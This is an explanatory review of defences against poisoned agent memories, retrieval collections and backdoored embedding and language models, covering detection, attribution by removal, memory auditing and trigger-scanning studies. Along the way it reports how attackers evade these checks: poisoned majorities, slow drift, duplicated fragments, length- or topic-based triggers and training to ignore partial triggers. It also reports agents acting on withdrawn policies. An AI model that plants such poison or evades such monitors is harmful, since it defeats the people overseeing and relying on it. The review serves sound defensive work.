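| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 69% → 71% | 38% | 80% → 15% | 66% → 15% |
| Llama-2-7B, RealtimeQA | 61% → 64% | 34% | 76% → 11% | 97% → 12% |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 57% → 56% | 31% | 38% → 9% | 93% → 10% |

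An undefended system has no guaranteed accuracy. Under the two attacks in the table, Mistral-7B with the keyword method answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, almost twice the guaranteed 38%. Accuracy against an attacker who knows the defence lies somewhere between those two figures, because the guarantee covers every passage an attacker could write and the measurements cover only two attacks. For multiple-choice questions, guaranteed accuracy was about 70%.

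Quality fell more for longer texts. On short biographies, a judge model's score for Mistral-7B fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100 with the keyword method. The defence made responses take 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. Ten separate calls didn't take ten times as long, because each handled a single passage.

RobustRAG protects the answer without flagging anything, so a false positive rate doesn't directly apply to it. An operator could still use its vote for detection by logging the passages behind outvoted answers, but many of those passages will be outdated or off-topic rather than malicious.

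Isolation also makes it harder to answer a question that needs two passages at once. If one document says that the supplier merged with another firm and a second gives that firm's account, neither answers the question alone. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into simpler ones. Isolation should also help against poison split across passages, because the model never reads the attacker's fragments together.

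### Reading the model's activations

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) examines a language model's activations rather than comparing passages. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each of the model's layers computes while processing text. The researchers found that these differ depending on whether the model is about to give a correct answer or an attacker's.

To build the detector, they first attacked their own systems and collected activations from both kinds of answer. They recorded the values at the last token of the input, across all layers, and rescaled them to a common range. They then trained a small neural network on groups of three: an anchor a, an example p of the same kind and an example n of the other kind. The network turns each into a vector, and training reduces this loss:

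L = max( distance(a, p) − distance(a, n) + margin, 0 )

The loss is zero when the anchor is farther from the example of the other kind than from the example of the same kind by at least the margin. To classify a new answer, the detector finds the closest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

Tan and colleagues tested the detector with five models, from GPT2-XL to Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, on three sets of questions. It caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. The 7.0% rate was for Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Tan and colleagues summarise the false positive rate as close to 1%, which fits most of the results but not that one.

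The detector only labels answers, so there is no attack success rate to compare before and after. Accuracy on clean data would change only if the application withheld flagged answers. In that case, up to 3% of the successful attacks in these tests would still reach the user, and the share of correct answers lost would equal the false positive rate. Classifying an answer took about two milliseconds and required no extra call to the language model.

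Detection worked about equally well whether one or all five of the retrieved texts were poisoned. A method that reads activations therefore doesn't need a majority of honest entries, unlike a vote or a consensus check. It has other requirements:

- The operator needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model don't have. The provider would have to run the detector for them.
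- Someone has to collect labelled examples of poisoned answers. All the attacks in the tests were known ones, and detection rates for other attacks may be lower.
- The activations must differ because of the poison. The test questions concerned public facts, such as the name of the highest mountain, which the models may have learned in training. The detector might partly be recognising a conflict between the text and what the model already knew. If so, it would do worse on a private fact such as the supplier's account number.

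Tan and colleagues published no test against an attacker who knows the detector. They acknowledge that releasing their code may lead to adaptive attacks and propose adding more signals to the detector.

### When the poisoned entries are in the majority

A-MemGuard and RobustRAG assume that most retrieved entries are clean. Wei and colleagues justify this by saying that an attacker can poison only a small fraction of a memory without being noticed. But only the retrieved entries count toward that majority. In the MemoryGraft experiment, poisoned entries were a small part of the store but nearly half of the entries retrieved.

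Attackers can gain a majority most easily on rare subjects. If a store of a million documents contains two that mention the supplier's account, an attacker needs to plant only three. Retrieving 20 passages instead of five doesn't help when the extra 15 are about something else. Many facts attackers would want to change, such as a small supplier's bank details or one patient's medication, appear in very few records.

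On a popular subject, the attacker can plant many copies. PoisonedRAG's five texts per question are enough to fill all the results of a search that returns five passages. When half of the ten passages were poisoned, RobustRAG's guaranteed accuracy fell to zero. Xiang and colleagues consider this a limit on any method that relies only on the passages, because a human reading the same ten couldn't tell which half was right.

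A-MemGuard could even do harm in this situation. If three of four retrieved memories are poisoned, the consensus plan is the attacker's. The system would then discard the one clean memory and store its reasoning as a lesson in what to avoid, so the agent would have to reconsider whenever it was about to act correctly.

Provenance can make a false majority harder to create. An application that knows who wrote each entry can give each author or website one vote, so that five copies from the same login count once. The attacker then needs several accounts, or a source that others copy from. Part of the detector in Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* looks for such groups by examining the metadata of entries as a batch, on the grounds that coordinated attacks show up there even when the wording looks normal. The abstract also criticises earlier defences for giving no bound on false positives that still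 holds when the language model changes. An operator who replaces the model behind a detector therefore has to measure its false positive rate again.

A vote between one honest record and one poisoned record gives no reason to prefer either. When there are too few independent sources, an application can decline to answer or ask the user to confirm, although this makes the assistant less useful.

### Attacks that no single step reveals

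All three methods check one query at a time, so they can't connect an agent's action with a write from weeks earlier. Checking whole sessions doesn't solve this, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), because the write and the later read each look normal in their own session.

Researchers at the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory, according to *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, an article by one of them in Homeland Security Newswire. They distinguished chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Checks on individual steps could miss backdoor-trigger and slow-drift attacks until the effects appeared in later interactions.

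A backdoor trigger, like a sleeper memory, has no effect until the right request arrives. Slow drift can get past a check even when every step has an effect. Suppose a memory contains a spending limit of 1,000 euros, and a detector accepts any change of up to 10%. After ten accepted increases of 10% each, the limit is about 2,594 euros. To notice the drift, the detector would have to compare the latest value with the original, which requires keeping the original.

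A monitor with a longer record can check the order of an agent's actions. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied attacks in which a poisoned memory supplies the address to which an agent sends data. In the architecture tested, a successful attack had to call the memory tool before the email tool, because the agent needed the address first. Sessions in which no data leaked rarely had this order. A monitor can check the order without reading any text. However, this check would miss attacks on an agent such as Hermes, which loads its memory files automatically, and would often flag an assistant that properly looks up a colleague's address before each email.

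*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem, also known as MAGE, a system that gives the detector its own memory. Before each action, a memory manager reads the latest step and updates a short summary of whatever matters for safety, such as an earlier attempt to obtain confidential files. A judge then assesses the proposed action against this summary. If the judge rejects the action, the system blocks it and tells a human operator why.

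The summary reduces the number of tokens to process. Suppose a task has 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each. A judge that reread the full history before every action would read about 1.3 million tokens in total. With a 500-token summary, the manager and the judge together would read roughly 2,000 tokens per step, or 100,000 in total.

Both parts of ShadowMem ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers trained for the purpose. In one test, malicious users led an agent to a harmful action through a series of harmless-looking tool calls. ShadowMem reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent kept 94.4% utility on harmless tasks. The defence used about 7,000 extra tokens per task. In another test, the attacker repeatedly placed instructions in the material that the agent read. None of these attacks succeeded with ShadowMem, and utility on harmless tasks was 73.0%, about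 the same as without a defence.

These results don't show that ShadowMem detects poisoned memories. Its designers explicitly exclude memory poisoning from the threats they consider, as well as goal drift, which resembles the slow drift in the Calgary study. They also assume that the attacker has no access to the defence. The agent can't edit the shadow memory, but its behaviour can influence what the manager writes there, so the isolation is only partial. The shadow memory would have to last for months to connect a supplier's PDF from May with a payment in July. It would then be another long-lived store whose contents depend partly on text from outsiders.

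## How can the entry behind a harmful action be found and removed?

When the supplier complains in July that nobody has paid its invoice, North's operator learns that a particular action was harmful, which no earlier check could establish. The operator can look up the request, the memories that the agent retrieved and the payment it made. The operator still has to find out which memory caused the payment, remove it and make sure it doesn't come back.

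### Removing one memory at a time

In attribution by removal, the operator runs the agent again on the same request with one memory missing and sees whether the harmful action disappears. The influence of a memory m is:

influence(m) = risk with all memories − risk without m

A language model may act differently on each run, so the risk should be measured over several runs. Suppose the agent retrieved three memories, and the risk is the share of 50 replays in which it sends the money to an account that isn't in the supplier register.

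| Missing memory | Risk | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| "The supplier allows 30 days for payment" | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "The supplier's account is 9903" | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| "The supplier prefers email" | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Nearly all of the risk comes from the false account number. The 0.02 for the payment term comes from a single replay (44 harmful payments instead of 45), so it is probably due to chance. Producing the table takes 200 runs, all with simulated tools, because a replay with real tools would pay the invoice again.

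This method measures a memory's effect, not whether someone poisoned it. If another memory explained how to log in to the bank, removing it would stop the agent from paying anyone. The risk would fall to zero, so this harmless memory would score higher than the false account number. The operator therefore also has to check whether the agent can still pay the right account after a memory is removed.

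### When two memories contain the same poison

Suppose the agent had already paid account 9903 once and recorded the payment. It now retrieves four memories, two of which name the account.

| Missing memory | Risk | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| The false account number | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| The agent's note of the earlier payment | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| The payment term | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| The email preference | 0.90 | 0.00 |
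| Both memories that name account 9903 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Removing either of the memories that name the account changes nothing, because the agent reads the number in the other. Both memories therefore score zero, and the harmless payment term ranks as the most suspicious single memory. The operator has to remove both to find the cause, but doesn't know which memories belong together. Five memories form 31 possible groups to test, and ten form 1,023. If the operator also repeats the search after each removal, another copy from further down the ranking can take the removed memory's place.

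The operator can also run the reverse test, giving the agent one memory at a time. Either of the two memories alone would make the agent pay account 9903, so this test would find both. However, it misses poison split across several entries, because no fragment works alone. Removing one entry at a time does detect split poison, because the attack fails if any fragment is missing. An attacker who plants two copies of each fragment defeats both tests.

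### Estimating a memory's effect while the agent runs

DriftGuard, the system by Pan and colleagues, aims to identify the responsible memory before the agent acts. It does replays in advance and trains a model to predict their results, which avoids a replay for each retrieved memory.

To prepare the training data, the system restores a recorded task to the point just before an action and continues it twice. One run uses the original memory, and the other uses a version that a language model has rewritten to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping the useful facts. This avoids the problem with the bank login, which the rewriting should leave intact. The system records four yes-or-no results: whether the next action changed, whether an attack stopped, whether a policy violation stopped, and whether a failed task now succeeded. It does this three times and takes the majority result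 for each.

Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to predict these four results from the request, the agent's history so far, the memory being scored and the other retrieved memories. The model scores each memory once while the agent works. If the highest of the four predicted probabilities reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent reads it.

The table shows how well DriftGuard found the responsible memories when the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The last two columns compare the share DriftGuard caught, when the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of the other memories, with the share caught by Claude Opus 5 with examples in its prompt. This was the best language model that Pan and colleagues tested as a judge.

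| Benchmark | Retrieved memories that caused harm or changed the action | Caught by DriftGuard | Caught by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 66.8% | 53.2% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55.2% | 39.8% |

On MPBench, the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, about 41 of every 1,000 retrieved memories were responsible. DriftGuard would catch 23 of them and raise 96 false alarms, so about one alert in five would be correct. That would be too few for automatic deletion, but a false alarm here only causes an unnecessary rewrite. Pan and colleagues could therefore set the threshold for a rewrite at a predicted probability of only 3% to 9% when they tested the complete system.

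Those tests covered three attacks on three sets of tasks. Without a defence, 20% to 77% of attacks succeeded. With DriftGuard, 3% to 6% did, and the agents completed more of their legitimate tasks in every case. DriftGuard added 1.52 seconds per task, about 80% of it for rewriting. A-MemGuard, which compares the reasoning behind retrieved memories, added 6.19 seconds, and 7% to 14% of attacks still succeeded. Replaying the task for each memory took roughly 20 times as long as DriftGuard.

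The agent's history mattered for the predictions. On AgentPoison, average precision was 0.61 with the history, 0.47 without it and 0.39 when the researchers shuffled it. The same memory can evidently be harmless at one point in a task and harmful at another.

DriftGuard has the same problem with copies because of its training data. If two memories contain the same poison, rewriting only one doesn't change the result, so both are labeled harmless. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture interactions among memories, and they don't guarantee that a rewritten memory is safe under attacks the system hasn't seen.

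### Auditing the memory after the harm

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts work after someone has noticed harmful actions, which makes it practical to rerun the agent repeatedly. For each harmful event, the system removes one retrieved memory at a time and runs the agent again. It then adds up each memory's influence over all the events.

MemAudit also looks for memories that don't fit in with the rest of the store. It links memories on similar subjects, and a language model trained to recognise contradictions compares them. A memory's anomaly score is:

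anomaly(m) = Σ similarity(m, n) × inconsistency(m, n)

The sum runs over the memory's neighbours n. After bringing influence and anomaly to a common scale, MemAudit combines them:

suspicion(m) = 0.6 × influence(m) + 0.4 × anomaly(m)

It deletes the highest-ranked memories only after scoring everything, so that an early deletion can't distort later results.

The anomaly score can compensate for the weakness of removal when there are only a few copies of the false memory. Suppose one false memory contradicts four true ones, and each contradicting pair has a similarity of 0.9 and an inconsistency of 1. The false memory scores 3.6 and each true one scores 0.9. With four false memories and one true one, the true memory scores 3.6 and looks like the anomaly.

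Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on two tasks poisoned with MINJA, which plants false records through ordinary conversation. In the question-answering task (QA), the false records made the agent give wrong answer labels whenever a question contained the word "food". In the shopping task (RAP), the agent should have looked for a toothbrush but bought a particular DenTek product instead. Poisoned records made up 20% of the memory in QA and 15% in RAP. The table gives attack success rates before and after deletion.

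| Task and model | Before | Random deletion | Influence only | Anomaly only | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| QA, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 49.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| QA, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| RAP, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 82.2% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
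| RAP, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 77.7% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Random deletion removed as many memories as MemAudit did but had almost no effect, so the ranking matters. However, the attack success rates of zero depend on the weight of 0.6. On QA with GPT-4o, 34% of attacks succeeded at a weight of 0.4 and 29% at 0.8. Tan and colleagues compared the weights on the same tasks they used for their main results, so it is unclear whether 0.6 would suit another agent.

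MemAudit also failed abruptly when more of the memory was poisoned. After the audit, 40% to 70% of attacks still succeeded with 25% of the QA memory poisoned, and 80% to 87% succeeded in RAP with 24% poisoned. Tan and colleagues explain that at these levels the poisoned memories support one another, and they suggest restoring an earlier state of the memory instead.

The MemAudit paper doesn't report how many harmless memories the method deleted, though it warns that the method may remove useful ones. In the QA tests, an attack success rate of zero means the agent answered every attacked question correctly, so the memories needed for those questions had survived. The tests don't show what happened to memories on other subjects.

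The audit also needs a reliable way to recognise harm. In RAP, the replays counted as harmful only if the agent bought the DenTek product, so the scoring depended on already knowing the attacker's goal. A customer's complaint could identify the harmful action instead, but the system can't investigate harm that nobody reports.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

Two systems from 2025 do similar work for document collections. Both start from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics, which works in rounds:

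1. It retrieves the k documents closest to the question.
2. A language model reads each one and judges whether it leads to the reported answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore its own background knowledge, since the question is what the document supports, not what is true.
3. The system removes the documents that the model flags and searches again.
4. It stops when it has found k documents that the model considers harmless.

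Copies cause less trouble here than in attribution by removal. If the attacker planted seven texts and k is five, the search first returns five of them, and the other two move up once those are removed. But the model may also flag a document that contains the same mistake but wasn't planted. According to Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, the method can also fail when an attacker disguises the connection between the text and the answer.

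RAGOrigin first narrows the search. It sorts the documents by similarity to the question, splits them into groups of k and has the model answer from each group separately, stopping after enough groups have produced a different answer. It then scores each remaining document on its closeness to the question in the embedding space, its relevance in meaning, and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The system averages the three scores and uses clustering to separate the poisoned documents from the rest, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

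Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on seven data sets, one with 16.7 million texts, and against 15 attacks, including three they designed to evade it. They report high accuracy throughout. But they assume that users report wrong answers honestly. An attacker who reports a correct answer as wrong could try to get the operator to delete the documents behind it. A person should therefore confirm that the answer is wrong before the system removes anything. Even a real mistake may come from the model's training rather than the documents.

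### Asking the agent to repair its memory

Users can also tell an agent to correct its own memory. Chen and colleagues tested this with the cases in MemSecBench. After the poison had entered memory, they made two copies of the memory. They gave one copy to an agent with a task that could trigger the harmful action, and asked an agent with the other copy to clean it up. The cleanup prompt was neutral, stayed the same in every case, and didn't reveal the poisoned text. A judge model then checked the memory itself, so an agent couldn't pass by just claiming to have deleted something.

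Averaged over the 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, the harmful content was gone in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but all the required harmless memories remained intact in only 62.5%. Both conditions held in 56.1%, so in about 30% of cases the agent removed the poison but damaged at least one required memory. A test that checks only whether the poison is gone would count those cases as successes.

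The results depended more on the combination of components than on any single component. With GPT-5.5 as the model and A-MEM as the memory system, repair fully succeeded in 93% of cases on OpenClaw but only 24% on Hermes. Resistance to attack was also a poor predictor of repair success. On OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replacing the built-in memory with A-MEM lowered the attack success rate only from 59% to 56% but raised the repair success rate from 46% to 88%.

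Chen and colleagues started the harmful task and the repair from separate copies of the same poisoned memory, so they didn't test whether the agent would still take the harmful action after the repair.

### Records that stay after their withdrawal

Many systems mark a record as withdrawn instead of deleting it, which preserves evidence for an investigation. The mark protects the agent only if the search respects it. Shen and colleagues, who found that agents followed withdrawn policies, identified three ways in which this goes wrong:

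- The system never records the withdrawal. Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 stored both policies without a mark when they had to work out from ordinary text that one replaced the other.
- The system records the withdrawal but doesn't tell the application. Zep returned withdrawn records without their status, so an application had nothing to filter by.
- The system records the withdrawal and makes it visible, but returns the record anyway. Graphiti did this by default, and Mem0 did it when the researchers switched on a setting that includes expired records.

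In tests of the third situation across nine scenarios and nine models, leaving out records marked as withdrawn reduced the rate of unsafe actions from 43.1% to zero. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts reduced it only to 37.2%, because nothing in the prompt showed which fact was outdated.

Shen and colleagues also built a guard that compares retrieved records and withholds the older of two that conflict. When records had no dates, an early version used their order in the search results to decide which was older. In one system, it withheld the current policy and kept the withdrawn one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from zero to 100%. The final version keeps both records and reports the conflict if it can't determine which is older.

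The filter stopped working reliably once agents saved their own decisions to memory. In a further test on Graphiti, an agent followed the withdrawn policy, and its decision went into memory as a new record. Later agents searched with the filter on, which hid the policy but not the decision. When the researchers stored such decisions directly, 72% of these later agents took the unsafe action in the next task and 83% did so two tasks later. When Graphiti processed the decisions in its usual way, it kept only 12% of them, and the corresponding rates were 7.5% and 12.8%.

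A second agent is not an independent check on the first if both read the same memory. Without the filter, a reviewing agent chose the unsafe action in 96% of the cases where the first agent had chosen it. Even when the first agent left no note, the reviewer chose the unsafe action in 82% of such cases, because its own search returned the withdrawn policy.

### Copies in summaries, caches and backups

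Most of an agent's memory can be text it wrote itself. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a run in which a memory system wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversational turns. Later memories can draw on earlier ones, so a false account number may pass from a document to a note and then to a monthly summary, with no links in the store to trace it back.

Deleting only the original has little effect on such copies. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) measured how much of a deleted record remained in summaries and found no statistically significant difference from deleting nothing. Three methods left nothing measurable behind: rewriting the summary from cleaned material, deleting the summary as well, or replacing the passage with a note that something had been removed. Rewriting preserves more useful information than the other two methods but requires the operator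 to have kept the original material.

Gradual forgetting doesn't solve the problem either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that many systems only lower the rank of old records, so the right query can still retrieve them. If a record is poisoned, that query may be the one the attacker chose to trigger it.

Searching for related records and deleting them only partly works. *MemCut* (2026) tested this with 456 private facts that users wanted an assistant to forget. After the clean-up, 48% to 86% of the facts were still recoverable from what remained. In a system that stored only the original messages, without summaries, the figure was about 60%, because other messages revealed the facts. A newly planted account number has fewer traces in other records than a fact about someone's life, but the agent adds more each time it uses the number.

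Copies of a deleted entry can remain outside the searchable memory. *Forget the Lineage* lists deleted rows in unused parts of database files, deleted embeddings in index files, and backups. Version 2.2.1 of Mem0 also writes the text of a deleted memory to its history table. These copies are a serious problem for someone who wants private data erased, but they can affect an agent's behaviour only if the text gets back into a prompt, for example when an administrator restores a backup.

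### Cleaning up after the false account number

According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), recovery has to cover all discoverable descendants of a record, including rules, saved plans and skills. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes four steps: identifying the derived records, invalidating them, clearing the caches, and rebuilding the rest from authorised sources.

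At North, the operator would first block the false record from search and keep a copy as evidence. If the application has provenance records, they show which notes and summaries drew on the false record. Without them, the operator can search for the number 9903, but will miss a note that says only "use the same account as last time". The agent then has to rewrite the affected summaries without the false record.

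If the poison has spread too far, restoring a copy of the memory saved before the poison arrived is more reliable. The supplier's PDF arrived on May 30 and the agent made the payment on July 13, so North would lose 44 days of legitimate memories or have to reprocess the legitimate material from those days.

The operator should repeat the payment request several times with simulated tools, along with related requests and some ordinary ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing deletion separately from task success, since an agent can complete a task while a deleted fact still influences its answer. One run should use an empty memory and no retrieved documents. If the agent still chooses the attacker's account, the cause must be somewhere else, such as the system prompt, a tool or the model itself.

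## Can a poisoned model be detected by inspecting it?

If North's agent still chooses account 9903 with an empty memory and no documents, the language model may contain a backdoor. The embedding model can also contain one, but this test does not check for it because the agent has nothing to search.

### How a backdoored embedding model misdirects a search

A backdoored embedding model gives ordinary queries nearly the same embeddings as a clean model does. When a query contains the trigger, the backdoored model places it close to an entry the attacker chose. Suppose North's store holds the supplier's current account details at (0.8, 0.6) and an old record of a closed account at (0, 1).

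| Query | Embedding | Similarity to current account | Similarity to closed account | Top result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | Current account |
| With the trigger | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | Closed account |

The old record would pass every check on the store. An employee wrote it, its signature is valid and its text contains no instructions. A detector such as MEMSAD, which compares entries with recent queries, would find nothing unusual unless one of those queries contained the trigger. AgentPoison produces a similar jump in the ranking without changing the model, but it has to plant records that a defender can find.

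The early demonstrations also needed text planted in the collection. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) used grammatical errors as the trigger. They altered part of the training data so that the embedding model learned to match questions containing errors with passages containing errors. They then added such passages to the collection, making up 0.048% of its text. Correctly written questions returned almost none of these passages.

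More recent attacks work on document collections that the attacker can't change. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, assume that a company downloads a backdoored embedding model and uses it to search its own documents. They trained two such models to return an existing article about Pavia Cathedral whenever a question contained the trigger word "author". They then gave a search agent 1,000 questions from each of two data sets. For at least 99.8% of the questions with the trigger, every search the agent made returned the article among the top three results. Answer quality, measured by overlap with the correct answers, fell by 22 to 30 points out of 100 with the trigger and by less than three without it.

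The backdoored models returned the cathedral article for 1.8% to 2.7% of ordinary questions, while the original models never did, so an operator who logs results could look for a document that keeps turning up for unrelated questions. They could also search the same store with an embedding model from another publisher and compare the results. But two harmless models will often disagree, and the comparison can expose the backdoor only if some of the queries activate it.

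Xu and colleagues also tried seven detectors on sets of questions, some of which contained the trigger. The best, Spectral Signatures, separated questions with the trigger from those without it well, but the attacker could weaken the separation with a little extra training and the backdoor still worked. Retraining on clean data didn't help either. In a related attack that hid useful documents, five more passes through clean training data left the harm practically unchanged.

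A backdoor in the language model takes effect after the search, so the search results may look normal. In *RAGLeak* (2026), an emoji in the query makes the language model leak private data. Adding the emoji left the top three documents unchanged for 80% to 86% of queries, depending on the data set.

### Three ways to inspect a model

Each of these inspections answers a different question about a downloaded model.

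| Inspection | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the file for executable code | The file contains code that the scanner recognises as dangerous | Whether it contains other malicious code, and what the model has learned |
| Comparing the file with the publisher's hash or signature | The file is the one the publisher released | Whether the publisher's model is harmless |
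| Searching the weights or outputs for a backdoor | A particular trigger changes the model's behaviour | Whether the model has other triggers |

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model file from behaviour in the model's weights. Malware can run as soon as someone loads the file. The best-known risk is pickle, a Python format for saving objects, because a pickle file can contain instructions that call functions on the computer that loads it.

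Scanners for model files have gaps, as source code scanners do. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 13,466 files in unsafe formats on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The site's scanner flagged only 38% of them, mainly because it covered only pickle and related formats. A file in an unsafe format isn't always malicious, so the other 62% aren't necessarily missed attacks.

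Two studies from 2025 tested scanners on malicious files. *PickleBall* explains that many scanners search for functions on a list of dangerous ones, and reports that malicious files using unlisted functions got past them. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, one scanner's verdict on a malicious file depended on the file's extension. Another scanner caught that file but didn't recognise a different format as a model. Hugging Face combines several scanners and displays the most severe verdict, which helps when at least one covers the format.

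A format such as safetensors is safer because it stores the weights as plain data and has no place for code. But as *DisarmRAG* (2025) points out, it doesn't protect against poisoned weights. A backdoored embedding model in safetensors format is still a valid file containing ordinary numbers.

Hashes and signatures work for model files as they do for stored records. The publisher's hash should come from somewhere other than the download page, where an attacker might replace both the file and the hash. Harmless compressed or retrained copies also have different hashes, so the comparison works only for exact copies. It also can't detect a backdoor the publisher planted, or poisoned data the publisher unknowingly trained on.

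### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Language models learn from large amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

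At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed, but 100 were not. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50, and the increase exceeded 200 in all the models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

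Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo on poisoned data, planting a backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage. With Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The result of 250 documents has several limits:

- The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for much larger ones.
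- Gibberish is a simple behaviour. Making an agent pay a different account only in a particular situation might take more examples.
- The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment on a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, more training on clean text gradually weakened it.
- The study assumes that the poisoned documents reach the training data. A publisher who filters the data might remove some of them.

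Even so, an honest publisher could unknowingly release and sign a backdoored model, and only a search for the backdoor itself could reveal this.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Trying every possible trigger phrase is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to output its training data. The scanner requires the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

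1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different settings for how it picks words. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into short candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate x in front of some ordinary prompts and computes a score, L(x). A low score is suspicious.
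4. It tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores on further prompts and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the output enough.

The score is a weighted sum of three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

Attention determines how strongly each part of the input influences how the model processes the other parts. In backdoored models, attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger tends to be low, so the first term is low. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it drops when the trigger forces a fixed reply. The last term is low when the answer the model would normally give has become improbable. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts.

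The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and on 13 clean ones.

| Models | Backdoored behaviour | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 41 backdoored | Repeats a fixed hostile sentence | 36 (88%) |
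| 6 backdoored | Writes insecure code | 5 (83%) |
| 13 clean | None | 0 |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, just as 15 harmless texts were too few for Agent Memory Guard. The tests behind the 88% were also less varied than the number of models suggests, because the researchers trained 39 of the 41 themselves with the same trigger and the same hostile sentence.

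BAIT, an earlier scanner, looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. On the Llama-3.1-8B models with the fixed sentence, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a detection rate of 77% for BAIT and 83% for their own scanner.

### Backdoors that the scanners miss

Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, may miss triggers that serve as a hidden fingerprint of a model, and can't examine models available only through an online service. An attacker could also train the model to ignore partial or inexact triggers.

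A backdoor's trigger can be a subject the user talks about, in any wording, rather than a specific phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods for reconstructing such triggers from a model's internals. These methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

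The trigger can be the length of the input. BAIT found none of the length-triggered backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026). Another detector, STRIP, adds text to an input and checks whether the output becomes unusually predictable. STRIP worked only when the added text happened to push the input past the attacker's length threshold.

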